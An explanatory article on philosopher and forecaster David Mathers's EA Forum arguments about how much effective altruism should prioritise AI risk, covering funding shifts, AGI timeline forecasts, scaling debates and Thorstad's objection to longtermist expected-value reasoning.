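# David Mathers on effective altruism's prioritization of AI risk over other cause areas

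## Effective altruism's shift toward AI, and where Mathers stands

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of donors, charities, researchers and people choosing careers who try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with limited money and time. In its early years its members cared most about global poverty, but several of its main organisations now put artificial intelligence first, and there has been a long argument over whether they should. David Mathers, a forecaster and former academic philosopher, takes part in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he argues about how much of the movement's money and attention the risks of AI should get.

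Effective altruists compare problems before they compare charities. They use the term *cause area* for a broad problem that people can direct donations or careers toward, such as global health, the welfare of farmed animals, pandemics or AI risk. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, looks for problems that are large, tractable and neglected relative to their size, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets, which matters because the first people to work in a field can usually take the best opportunities. Multiplying the three gives a problem's score, so a vast problem that nobody can affect scores zero, and one that already has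 plenty of money may score below a smaller problem that has none.

AI risk does well on scale if one accepts that advanced AI poses an *existential risk*, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. It does better still under *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Whether it is neglected is harder to settle. In December 2025, commenting on Yarrow Bouchard's forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025), Aïda Lahlou asked how anyone could still call AI neglected when governments and investors were investing so much in it. Mathers answered that most people who work in AI are trying to make it more capable and reliable, which is not the same as trying to reduce existential risk. He granted that one could argue the reliability work counts, but thought this far from obvious.

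### Careers, money and opinion

80,000 Hours took the clearest step toward AI in March 2025, when it published *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, and many people joined the movement through it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, though definitions differ. The organisation said its main reason was that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, while fairly little work had gone into reducing the risks.

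80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and that ranking did not change. But its staff would now do little or no research on careers in cause areas unrelated to AI, publish almost nothing new about them, apply stricter standards before listing jobs in them, and spend less effort on building the EA community. The old articles would stay online. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the other areas would become more neglected as a result, which by effective altruism's own reasoning makes an additional person working on them somewhat more valuable.

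One reader, Rocky, replied that 80,000 Hours should have launched a separate organisation for AGI and kept the old service running under the old name, because thirteen years of trust and refinement would be hard to rebuild. A staff member replying for 80,000 Hours said that a second website was still possible, but that deciding what to do with the staff and website they already had was harder, and that the current website did not convey the urgency they felt.

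By October 2025 the argument had moved on to the purpose of the whole movement. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill (2025), a philosopher and one of EA's founders, wrote that some people now saw EA as a legacy movement that would fade away, while others wanted it to return to classic causes such as global health and animal welfare. He wanted neither, and proposed that EA take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, well beyond the usual work on AI safety. His list of neglected topics includes the welfare of AI systems, the character that developers give them, their power to persuade people and disrupt public reasoning, the concentration of power in a few human hands, and the governance of space. Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that AGI is close, but the proposal makes AI the movement's central subject, which is what critics of the shift object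 to.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from the second half of 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. In December 2025, a commenter called Mjreard had defended EA's focus on AI partly on the grounds that the effort was small, involving a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 alone exceed that amount.

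The head of this grantmaking gives two reasons for the hurry. The first is that many experts, and the head of grantmaking too, have shortened their *timelines*, their estimates of when AGI or something comparably transformative will arrive. The second is that Coefficient expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations that can use their money well. According to the same post, most of the work would be worth doing even if timelines turned out to be long. This is close to Mathers's view, and it makes the size of the budget poor evidence of how soon the funder expects AGI.

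The shift toward AI has not reduced global health funding, at least at Coefficient Giving. In December 2025 Coefficient promised $175 million for 2026 to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. It then raised the promise to $1 billion, in what it called a "one-off surge". GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts the evaluator's grants at $418 million for 2025 and over $400 million for roughly the first half of 2026. Coefficient's largest single grants do not favour AI either. When it announced $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, funded together with GiveWell, it described the grant as its largest ever. Its largest grant for AI safety was $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

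Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, the last complete year, up more than 50% on the year before. The $351 million for AI was therefore at most about 35% of the total, although some AI policy grants may fall outside that category. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million for people and farm animals combined. So the complaint that AI has taken over the movement fits 80,000 Hours much better than the largest funder's spending. However, Coefficient describes the surge in health money for 2026 as a one-off, while it says it means to keep scaling its AI and biosecurity funding as long as it finds good opportunities.

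Opinion among members is more evenly split than either the career advice or the talk on the forum would suggest. The latest figures come from the 2024 EA Survey, with about 1,850 respondents. As Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, summarises it, around 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and around 70% said the same of global health and poverty. AI was slightly more likely to be someone's single top cause. Asked how they would divide EA's resources, respondents gave on average 36.6% to near-term causes that help people, 35.0% to longtermist causes, 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals and 10.0% to everything else. (The researchers averaged each category separately, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

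Engagement with EA predicted the answers better than anything else. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones. The people who run EA organisations probably resemble the highly engaged, and if so, those organisations will lean further toward AI than the movement's membership does. AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have climbed steadily since the survey first included them. These results predate the decision at 80,000 Hours and the growth in grants, so they may understate how far opinion favours AI in late 2026.

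Work on other catastrophic risks seems to have lost out to AI. On 19 December 2025 Denkenberger, commenting under Bouchard's post, wrote that EA had heavily cut its funding for such work and that he thought this was a mistake. He disclosed ties to ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. When Bouchard asked how large the cut was, Denkenberger was "not sure exactly", but said that ALLFED and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had been forced to shrink, and that Good Ancestors, Global Shield, the EA Hotel, the Institute for Law & AI and others had been forced to switch almost entirely to AI. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, now gave nearly all its money to AI.

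This account comes from one person, whose own organisation was among those that lost out on funding, and it gives no sums. But it is quite specific, and nobody in the thread disputed it. Biosecurity is an exception, as Coefficient's grants for it rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million in 2026 by the time of its post. The funding squeeze Denkenberger describes seems to have fallen on smaller groups working on things like nuclear war and food supply, so it would not show up in a funder's totals for AI and biosecurity.

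### Mathers and the positions on either side of him

Mathers describes himself on his forum profile as a superforecaster, a former philosophy PhD, and a member since 2012 of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. He also says he is trying to get into AI governance. Superforecasters have a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. On 13 November 2025, in a comment on Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), he said he was working at the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters about the future of AI.

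Mathers has written few posts of his own. In 2022 he summarised and criticised a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on sharing the world with digital minds, and in 2023 he shared a round-up of reasons to doubt that transformative AI is coming soon. In May 2025 he asked whether anyone had a convincing answer to the philosopher David Thorstad's criticisms of longtermism and of the value of reducing existential risk. His views on priorities are drawn here mostly from his replies to other people, the main ones dating from November and December 2025.

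80,000 Hours, on one side of Mathers, holds that AGI may be near and that AI should therefore come first. It is more cautious about the date than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It calls AGI by 2030 plausible but "far from guaranteed", based on the resources going into AI development and the speed of recent progress. It also argues that people who act now can still shape the laws and norms for AGI, which do not exist yet, and that few people are doing so. The organisation calls its decision a bet that might not succeed, but thinks it is the right one given the information available. It does not conclude that everyone should work on AI. The staff member who answered Rocky called work on present suffering "incredibly valuable" and said that the new strategy concerned only where 80,000 Hours should focus its own efforts next.

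Mathers thinks AGI is probably not near, but that betting on AI safety and governance work is reasonable anyway. He put this most compactly on 8 December 2025. He had been explaining how EA came to care about AI, and another commenter, Linch, objected that such a history treats the belief as an error that needs explaining. Mathers granted that this was fair, then added in brackets that he thought "EAs overrated the imminence of AGI and the risk of takeover on average", but that it was "still at least reasonable to believe" that work on AI safety and governance "can have very high expected value", for roughly the reasons EAs give. Takeover here means AI systems seizing control from people. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can outweigh a good chance of doing something modest.

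Mathers is sceptical about AI timelines but does not oppose AI safety work. A month before his December comment, he guessed that real AGI was about 25 years away and said in the same exchange that it was good people were preparing now. In the December comment, "on average" leaves room for EAs who got it right, and "at least reasonable to believe" is weaker than saying that the believers are correct. He also doesn't say what share of the budget should go to AI, so his comment is compatible with thinking that EA spends too much on it or too little.

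Yarrow Bouchard, who has followed the movement since before it had a name, thinks the shift is a mistake. She does not deny that people will build AGI one day, and she was writing about its importance in 2015, but she thinks "it's not even close to the moment" and considers the chance of AGI within a decade negligible in practice. She also doubts that anyone can usefully prepare for a technology whose scientific basis nobody knows yet. But much of her anger is about standards. She asks how a movement that began with rigorous evaluation of charities came to accept forecasts built on intuition and on graphs that she considers invented, and she wants its members to re-examine the whole argument from the beginning. When another commenter, Jason, pointed out that bad reasoning about AI and too much spending on AI are separate charges, she conceded that a more careful EA might end up with much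 the same allocation as before, but said nobody could know without doing the work.

Mathers has more sympathy for Bouchard than their exchanges suggest at first. In a comment on her post about scaling, he told her that he usually upvotes what she writes about AGI because she asks hard questions of people who may simply be following what they take to be the EA consensus. He objected to her near-certainty, which he thought made it easier for those people to ignore her. She has not changed her mind. Her profile lists a post from October 2026 about the "sloppy research" behind fears of superhuman AI. The same year, the head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving wrote that the people who had taken short timelines seriously were looking increasingly correct.

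## How likely AGI is soon: Mathers's estimates against higher and lower ones

Mathers gave all his numbers about AGI on 13 November 2025, while arguing with Bouchard under her post on scaling, which she had originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence". Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, and said her best guess might be below 1 in 10,000 if she really stopped to think about it. Two weeks later, she put the chance by the end of 2034 at significantly less than 1 in 5,000.

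Mathers replied that experts would probably disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute, where he worked, had just asked AI experts and superforecasters about three scenarios for AI in 2030. Their median answer for the fastest, the "rapid scenario", was 23%, though Bouchard disputes what that figure measures.

### The rapid scenario and Mathers's numbers

In the rapid scenario, AI systems at the end of 2030 can compete with or surpass the best human minds and workers. People still set the overall direction but can leave the daily work to AI. AI researchers finish in days, weeks or months what used to take years, and produce advances such as cancer cures tailored to one patient. No freelance software engineer, paralegal, bookkeeper or call centre worker can outperform AI. AI can make an album as good as the Grammy winner, or write a novel of Booker Prize quality, turn it into a film and negotiate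 the contracts. Driverless taxis are 99.9% safer than human-driven cars. A robot can go into any home in the world, make the local hot drink, wash up and fix the plumbing.

Mathers had answered the survey as a superforecaster. He couldn't remember his answer, but thought it was "maybe 2-3%". He called himself a considerable sceptic of the scenario, and added that the chances were "getting rather higher by 2040". He also thought, but wasn't certain, that the survey was about whether anyone would have built models capable of all this, not whether companies would be using them.

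Mathers estimated AGI separately, saying that his median for "real AGI" was probably 25 years away, or around 2050. He did not define the term or give a probability of AGI by 2030, so the 2–3% shouldn't be used as one. He distinguished AGI from the rapid scenario because AI in that scenario might still be unable to replace manual labour, which is a little odd because the scenario includes robot plumbers. Bouchard, by contrast, argued that the scenario must require something well beyond AGI, since she is a general intelligence and can't make a Grammy-quality album or run a company.

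A median of 2050 is not unusual among forecasters. In spring 2026 the same expert panel answered a question about AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not falls between 2050 and 2065. Mathers is therefore not unusually sceptical compared with the panel, though he is by the standards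 of the EA Forum.

### Bouchard's case that scaling will not get there

Bouchard defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little new data. Her main example of a system without it is AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard assumes, very generously, that a human professional plays 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. That comes to 23 years of play, so people still learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. People also keep learning, and she suggests that top players worked out how to beat AlphaStar after playing it repeatedly.

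Most people who expect AGI soon accept that AI learns inefficiently, but think more computing power and data will make up for it. Bouchard disputed this, citing a calculation from *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) by Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of EA's founders. Ord looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. AI companies had come to rely on it as the gains from pre-training, in which models learn to predict text, slowed.

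Ord started from charts OpenAI had published of its models' scores on a mathematics competition. Letting a model think for 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more computing for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is half the slope on a logarithmic scale, so matching the gain from longer thinking would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more computing for reinforcement learning. Ord then estimated how much more would match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which had needed about 100 times more pre-training. Earlier estimates equated that increase with 1,000 times more thinking, so the same squaring gives 1,000,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning.

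The first millionfold increase in reinforcement learning had at most doubled the cost of training, because companies had started with so little of it, but the next would multiply the whole cost by a million. xAI had trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, and Ord calculated that another GPT-sized step would require replacing every chip with five data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity. Bouchard stressed that this was the requirement for one more step, not for AGI.

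Her other arguments would hold even if computing were free. Models cannot learn from video the way they learn from text, and she thinks an AGI would have to see. For many skills, the data don't exist. There are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, for instance, because of privacy. Most jobs keep changing, so a system that needs thousands of examples will always lag behind. She also asked why, if language models could generalise, none had produced a correct new idea in any field, with around a billion people using them.

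I find this last argument the most convincing of the set as it stood in 2025, because it relies on what models did and needs no extrapolation.

 That also makes it the easiest to check against later events.

### Mathers's replies

Mathers agreed with more of this than the tone of the exchange suggests. He was "pretty dubious" that any realistic amount of scaling would turn current techniques into AGI, but he denied that anyone had proved it impossible. Nobody knows how much computing AGI needs, with today's methods or with those of 2029, so nobody can say that it exceeds a physical limit. He expected companies to run out of money before they reached such a limit. Much recent progress had also come from better algorithms, and algorithms could keep improving after scaling slowed.

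Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later made a similar reply to Ord himself in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepted that longer thinking often helps more than additional reinforcement learning. But Ord had read his slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one experiment, at much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Epoch AI also estimated, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Ord's calculation is a good reason to doubt that companies can keep making progress in one particular way. It doesn't show that AI progress has a limit, and Bouchard went too far in calling continued scaling physically impossible.

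Mathers also pointed to how far AI had come in about seven years. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about an idea he had once considered for a philosophy paper, and it raised a clever objection that he hadn't thought of and was fairly sure nobody had published. In 2018, he said, AI could do basically nothing outside specialised uses. Bouchard called this ahistorical, and Mathers conceded that he had been inexact. His better argument was that AI techniques may be general even if each system is narrow. When he studied cognitive science, people doubted that neural networks could learn natural language, but similar techniques now work on language, images, code, Go and proteins. He described this as a layperson's explanation of his own view, and said it shouldn't persuade anyone else.

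Bouchard also expects the valuations of AI companies to crash, and thinks a crash should count as evidence about AGI. Mathers objected that she moved too quickly from "scaling won't reach AGI" to "the boom is a bubble", since AI models could earn vast sums without being AGI. In a later thread he gave the example of models that were not much use working alone but made most office workers far more productive. Bouchard answered that the evidence is asymmetric, just as a computer's inability to play chess competently would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, while its ability to do so would be weaker evidence for it. That is a fair point, but a crash could also come from too much borrowing or competition while the models kept improving. Bouchard had also told Mathers that she was much less sure of the bubble than of her view on AGI, and that she had written around 100 articles on how AI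 could make money without AGI.

### The case for short timelines

Anthropic, which develops Claude, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which quotes the statement, is sceptical of the date.

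Much of the case for short timelines rests on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses a simple model of this loop to predict when AI will be able to take over coding from human programmers. The model starts from the present "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers behind the *AI 2027* scenario, put the present uplift at 2, so the growing quantity starts at 1.

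The forecast then depends heavily on the starting uplift, which is hard to measure. A study by the evaluation group METR found an uplift as low as 1.04, which METR thought was biased downward, while an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 makes the growing quantity 25 times smaller, so at the same growth rate it would need between four and five more doublings to reach the same target.

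Mathers thought there were "moderately decent reasons" to believe in such a loop. Bouchard thinks it can't make AGI arrive sooner, because an AI able to do AI research would already be close to AGI. Her objection holds if AI does either all or none of a researcher's job. But if AI can speed up parts of the job, as the uplift figures suggest, the loop can begin much earlier.

People with short timelines have also revised them in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The 2033 date is about 17 years before Mathers's median, though Metaculus uses its own definition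 of AGI.

### The evidence up to December 2026

Bouchard warned that even waiting until January 2031 wouldn't settle her disagreement with Mathers, and the arithmetic supports her. If the rapid scenario hasn't arrived by then, that outcome will favor a forecast of 0.01% over one of 2.5% by a factor of only about 1.03, whereas its arrival would favor the higher forecast by a factor of 250. Progress on the scenario's separate markers is more informative because it is already visible.

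AI has improved most at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of the same name, against about 21% for the next best model in its comparison. The same model scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the code. AI's work is still worse than a professional's on most of the freelance projects, but there are four years left for it to improve.

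Progress in research is much more uneven. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Yet models still do badly at more ordinary research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects, and graded them as they would a colleague. The top models averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Mathematics may have moved so much faster partly because computers can check proofs.

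There is less evidence about creative work. Epoch AI's tasks included graphic design, and models fell short there too, though making a chart for a report is far from writing a prize-winning novel and making the film of it. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a robotics test, up from 27.6% for the previous version, but Anthropic ran that test itself, in simulation. The result is weak evidence about whether a robot could fix the plumbing in a stranger's house, which looks like the marker furthest from being met.

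These results weaken some of what Bouchard wrote in 2025. She asked why no model had ever produced a new and correct idea, a question that has lost much of its force because solving an open problem in mathematics requires such an idea. She also dismissed nearly all benchmarks as evidence about AGI, with ARC-AGI as perhaps the only exception. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9%, and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

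According to the software vendor MindStudio, OpenAI's chart compared Astra with older models tested under less favourable conditions, and the ARC Prize team cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence. Still, this was the kind of test Bouchard respected, and it measures something close to what she said AI lacked. Her points about video, missing data and the enormous amount of training models need still hold. Ord's arithmetic may hold too, but AI still progressed rapidly for a year, as Mathers had said it might.

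Anthropic's forecast looks too early, at least for most disciplines. AI's performance in mathematics fits it, but a system that can't do a research assistant's work to an employer's satisfaction does not yet match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Estimates also depend on how AGI is defined. When OpenAI released Astra, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman was saying AGI had arrived.

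In June 2023, Mathers shared *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an article in The Gradient by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang that gives reasons to expect this unevenness. Mathers (2023), in *Interesting shallow round-up of reasons to be skeptical that transformative AI*, called the article "pretty shallow" but thought most of its lines of thought worth considering. One of the article's arguments is that whatever is essential and hard to improve holds back growth, so automating most tasks has a very different effect from automating all of them. Similarly, a few steps in producing ideas that AI can't do may slow down the rest.

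Mathers does not seem to have published a revised forecast in 2026, so his numbers are now more than a year old. His 2–3% is easier to defend if the whole scenario has to come true, including the robots and novels, than if AI only has to outperform people at software and office work. His median of 25 years still matched the panel's in the spring, but the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. Its experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR measured a model at just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

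## Whether a small chance justifies the spending: AI risk against global health and animal welfare

Mathers has doubts about timelines but still thinks AI risk deserves money. On 5 December 2025, in the thread under Bouchard's post on the AI bubble, he agreed that even a fairly small chance of AGI arriving soon was "extremely worth worrying about". Bouchard had cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Mathers said that if the other 24% think current approaches will produce AGI, that outcome is likely enough to justify EA's money and concern, though he wondered whether some of them had answered "don't know".

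### Small chances and large stakes

Three days later he described a divide within EA. Some people believe strongly in the online forum LessWrong's ideas about imminent AGI. Others, he thought, mainly want to make bets with positive expected value and a small chance of succeeding, and they work on AI "just in case AGI arrives soon". Much of the academic work on longtermism at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute defended such bets, and Mathers pointed out that it kept appearing in philosophy journals that reject about 90% of submissions. He also noted that MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* cited an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. People were betting heavily on AI at odds like that before the belief in imminent AGI became popular.

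The philosopher Richard Chappell made the same case in the thread by comparing AI safety to aviation safety and insurance. He wrote that a decision should depend on whether the chance of imminent AGI is high enough to warrant precautions, and that a stock market crash wouldn't show the precautions had been unreasonable.

Bouchard denied that she was ignoring small chances. She thought AGI extremely unlikely within a decade, and she also argued that money spent later, when people know more about how AGI will work, will do vastly more good than money spent now. She asked how much anyone would spend on defence against aliens, given that the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb sees a 30–40% chance that threatening alien probes have entered the solar system. Mjreard replied that physics gives good reason to think an alien invasion very unlikely, but nobody knows where AI progress will stop.

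Her argument for waiting is better than the one about aliens. If AGI is 25 years away, as Mathers guessed, much of the money could be spent later. But Mjreard's list of the field's main work includes testing models for dangerous capabilities, studying their internal workings and researching export controls, and most of this work concerns AI that already exists. Waiting also requires some confidence that the warning will come early enough to train people and pass laws.

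If the chance of AGI is 10%, the chance that a donation does any good is lower. To estimate it, one has to multiply the 10% by the chance that AGI would end in catastrophe, and then by the share of that danger that the extra work removes. Mathers has said that EAs overrate the risk of takeover on average, but in these exchanges he gives no figure for that risk or for how much the work reduces it. So he explains why low odds of AGI aren't a sufficient reason to stop spending, but not how much to spend.

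### What else the money could do

Mjreard thought that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade was enough to justify EA's current efforts, even after counting what the money could have done elsewhere. Another commenter, Arepo, disagreed, arguing that the answer also depends on how likely AI is to arrive after this decade and how dangerous everything else is. Arepo suggested two beliefs, either of which would imply that EA was overspending on AI. The first is that if AI doesn't arrive soon, it may not arrive for a very long time, since the failure of today's methods would be evidence against further scaling. The second is that other catastrophes have a 1–2% chance of happening each year, and that recovering from a collapse would be so hard that a collapse is nearly half as bad as extinction.

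The second belief makes a large difference. A yearly risk of 1–2% comes to about 10–18% over a decade. Counted as half as bad as extinction, that is equivalent to a 5–9% chance of extinction. A 10% chance of transformative AI, with an illustrative one in ten chance that it kills everyone, is a 1% chance of extinction. On these numbers, nuclear war and similar dangers are the bigger problem, and the case for prioritizing AI would have to rest on tractability or neglectedness. However, Arepo described the yearly figures as the more pessimistic estimates, and at a tenth of that risk the two problems are roughly equal.

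Arepo also thought that some AI safety work increases existential risk. Arepo's examples were Leopold Aschenbrenner's call for an arms race with China, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to sabotage countries that cross a threshold in AI development, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's support for airstrikes on data centres. Mjreard answered that Hendrycks and Yudkowsky were describing what would follow from their strategies, not advocating it, and that very little EA money went to any of these people. Arepo called the first point "grossly disingenuous", because Yudkowsky had written about what "we need" to do.

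A commenter posting as David T made a broader objection that doesn't rely on airstrikes. Even a pause that a legislature adopted after careful lobbying could do harm, if the AI it stopped would have helped medical research and never become dangerous. Some EA theories of how to make AI go well also contradict one another. Donors have supported both a charity that became a commercial AI developer and lobbyists who want to halt AI, and David T found it implausible that both were good causes.

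This objection is a harder problem for Mathers than the low odds of success. A bet with a small chance of success can still be a good one, but only if it is more likely to help than to harm, or if the help would be larger than the harm. Mathers didn't reply to Arepo or David T in the thread. The objection is much weaker against testing models than against lobbying or geopolitical strategy, so it is more a reason to choose carefully within AI safety than to leave the field.

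Aïda Lahlou accepted that a low probability multiplied by massive stakes can justify a lot of spending. She asked whether the scale was right and how anyone would decide. Mathers's reply to her about neglectedness, that most work on AI isn't meant to reduce existential risk, doesn't answer that question.

On 18 February 2026 Lahlou wrote again to say she had changed her mind. She had thought that language models lacked abstract reasoning and that progress on it would take years. Then she learned that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI test in December 2024, whereas the best GPT models had risen only from 0% to 5% over four years. She now thought that existing methods could scale to AGI. She also wrote that very few people work on safety while most AI work makes the problem worse, which is close to what Mathers had told her. She called a huge investment in AI safety "completely justifiable".

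Ten days later, after Bouchard had objected, Lahlou said that she too considered AGI "quite unlikely" within a decade, but her argument no longer depended on its being likely. She argued that AI already makes cyberattacks and disinformation cheaper, and she worried about armed forces using it to choose targets without human oversight. Unlike Mathers's case, which relies on a small chance of a vast harm, hers relies on harms that are fairly probable. It supports work on misuse and regulation more directly than work on controlling a future superintelligence.

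### Thorstad's objection: how much survival is worth

Mathers's main doubt about the argument concerns the size of the stakes. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (May 2025), Mathers asked whether any leading organisation or longtermist had properly answered Thorstad, a philosopher who used to work at the Global Priorities Institute. Longtermists often value a small reduction in extinction risk very highly because so many people could live in the future. Thorstad thinks they overestimate that number, because humanity could survive one danger and still be wiped out by a later one, and because population may not grow to fill the available resources, since fertility has fallen below replacement as countries have become richer.

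Suppose that each century humanity survives has the value *v*, and that the risk of extinction in every century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …], which adds up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With a risk of 10% per century, that is 9*v*, the value of nine centuries.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which covers this century and the expected value of all later ones. The project is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only *v*, the value of one century.

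The result is very different if risk falls later. Longtermists use the term *time of perils* hypothesis for the idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which risk will be very low. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 10% to 9.9% under different assumptions about the future. The numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Risk in later centuries | Gain, in centuries of value |
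|---|---|
| 10% for ever | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 from the next century | about 100 |
| 10% for ten more centuries, then 1 in 100,000 | about 35 |
| 10% for fifty more centuries, then 1 in 100,000 | about 0.5 |
| 10% for a hundred more centuries, then 1 in 100,000 | about 0.013 |

Most of the value therefore depends on risk becoming very low fairly soon. Even the value in the first row is not small by ordinary standards, because a hundredth of a century is a year of life for everyone in the world. Thorstad's result removes the astronomical numbers, and AI safety then has to compete with other causes on cost.

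### Whether people will settle other stars

Mathers gave his own view of the time of perils in an undated comment, apparently written shortly before his question. He thought there was "at least 25% chance" that existential risk would fall below 1 in 100,000 per century after a few generations of expansion to other stars, with around 60 colonies planning to expand further. Most dangers other than AI threaten a civilisation on one planet, and it is hard for any single disaster to reach everyone across many stars because nothing travels faster than light.

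But he also thought people might be underrating the chance that humanity won't bother to settle other stars if nobody on Earth gains much from it. Mathers had described another possibility two years earlier in *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System* (2023). He argued that a government can't control settlements many light years away, so it might send machines to harvest energy and materials and bring them home. This would waste resources but keep the government in charge, and most people, or their digital descendants, might still live in one solar system. He wrote the post after a couple of days' thought, with no scientific background, and told readers to treat it with caution.

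The 25% therefore applies only if settlement happens, and Mathers gives no probability for that. If we assume, again for illustration, a one in ten chance of settlement and ten more dangerous centuries first, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.25 × 35, or about 0.9 centuries. That is still almost 90 times the gain under constant risk. His doubts about space greatly reduce the value of preventing extinction, but it stays above Thorstad's figure. The estimate is weaker for AI, because Mathers exempts AI from his claim that most risks apply to a single planet. A hostile AI might be able to follow people to other stars.

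### The replies to Thorstad

The most upvoted reply to Mathers came from a commenter called trammell, who thought others had refuted Thorstad's important arguments before he made them. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill had already argued that giving to groups that track asteroids does more than twice as much good in the long term as a top GiveWell charity does in the short term, even on fairly low estimates of the future's value. Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, objected that longtermists mostly fund work on AI rather than asteroids, and that nobody can predict the effects of AI work nearly as well. Trammell answered that he was only saying Thorstad had failed to answer an earlier argument in one of his papers, not defending AI risk reduction or longtermism, which leaves most of Mathers's question open.

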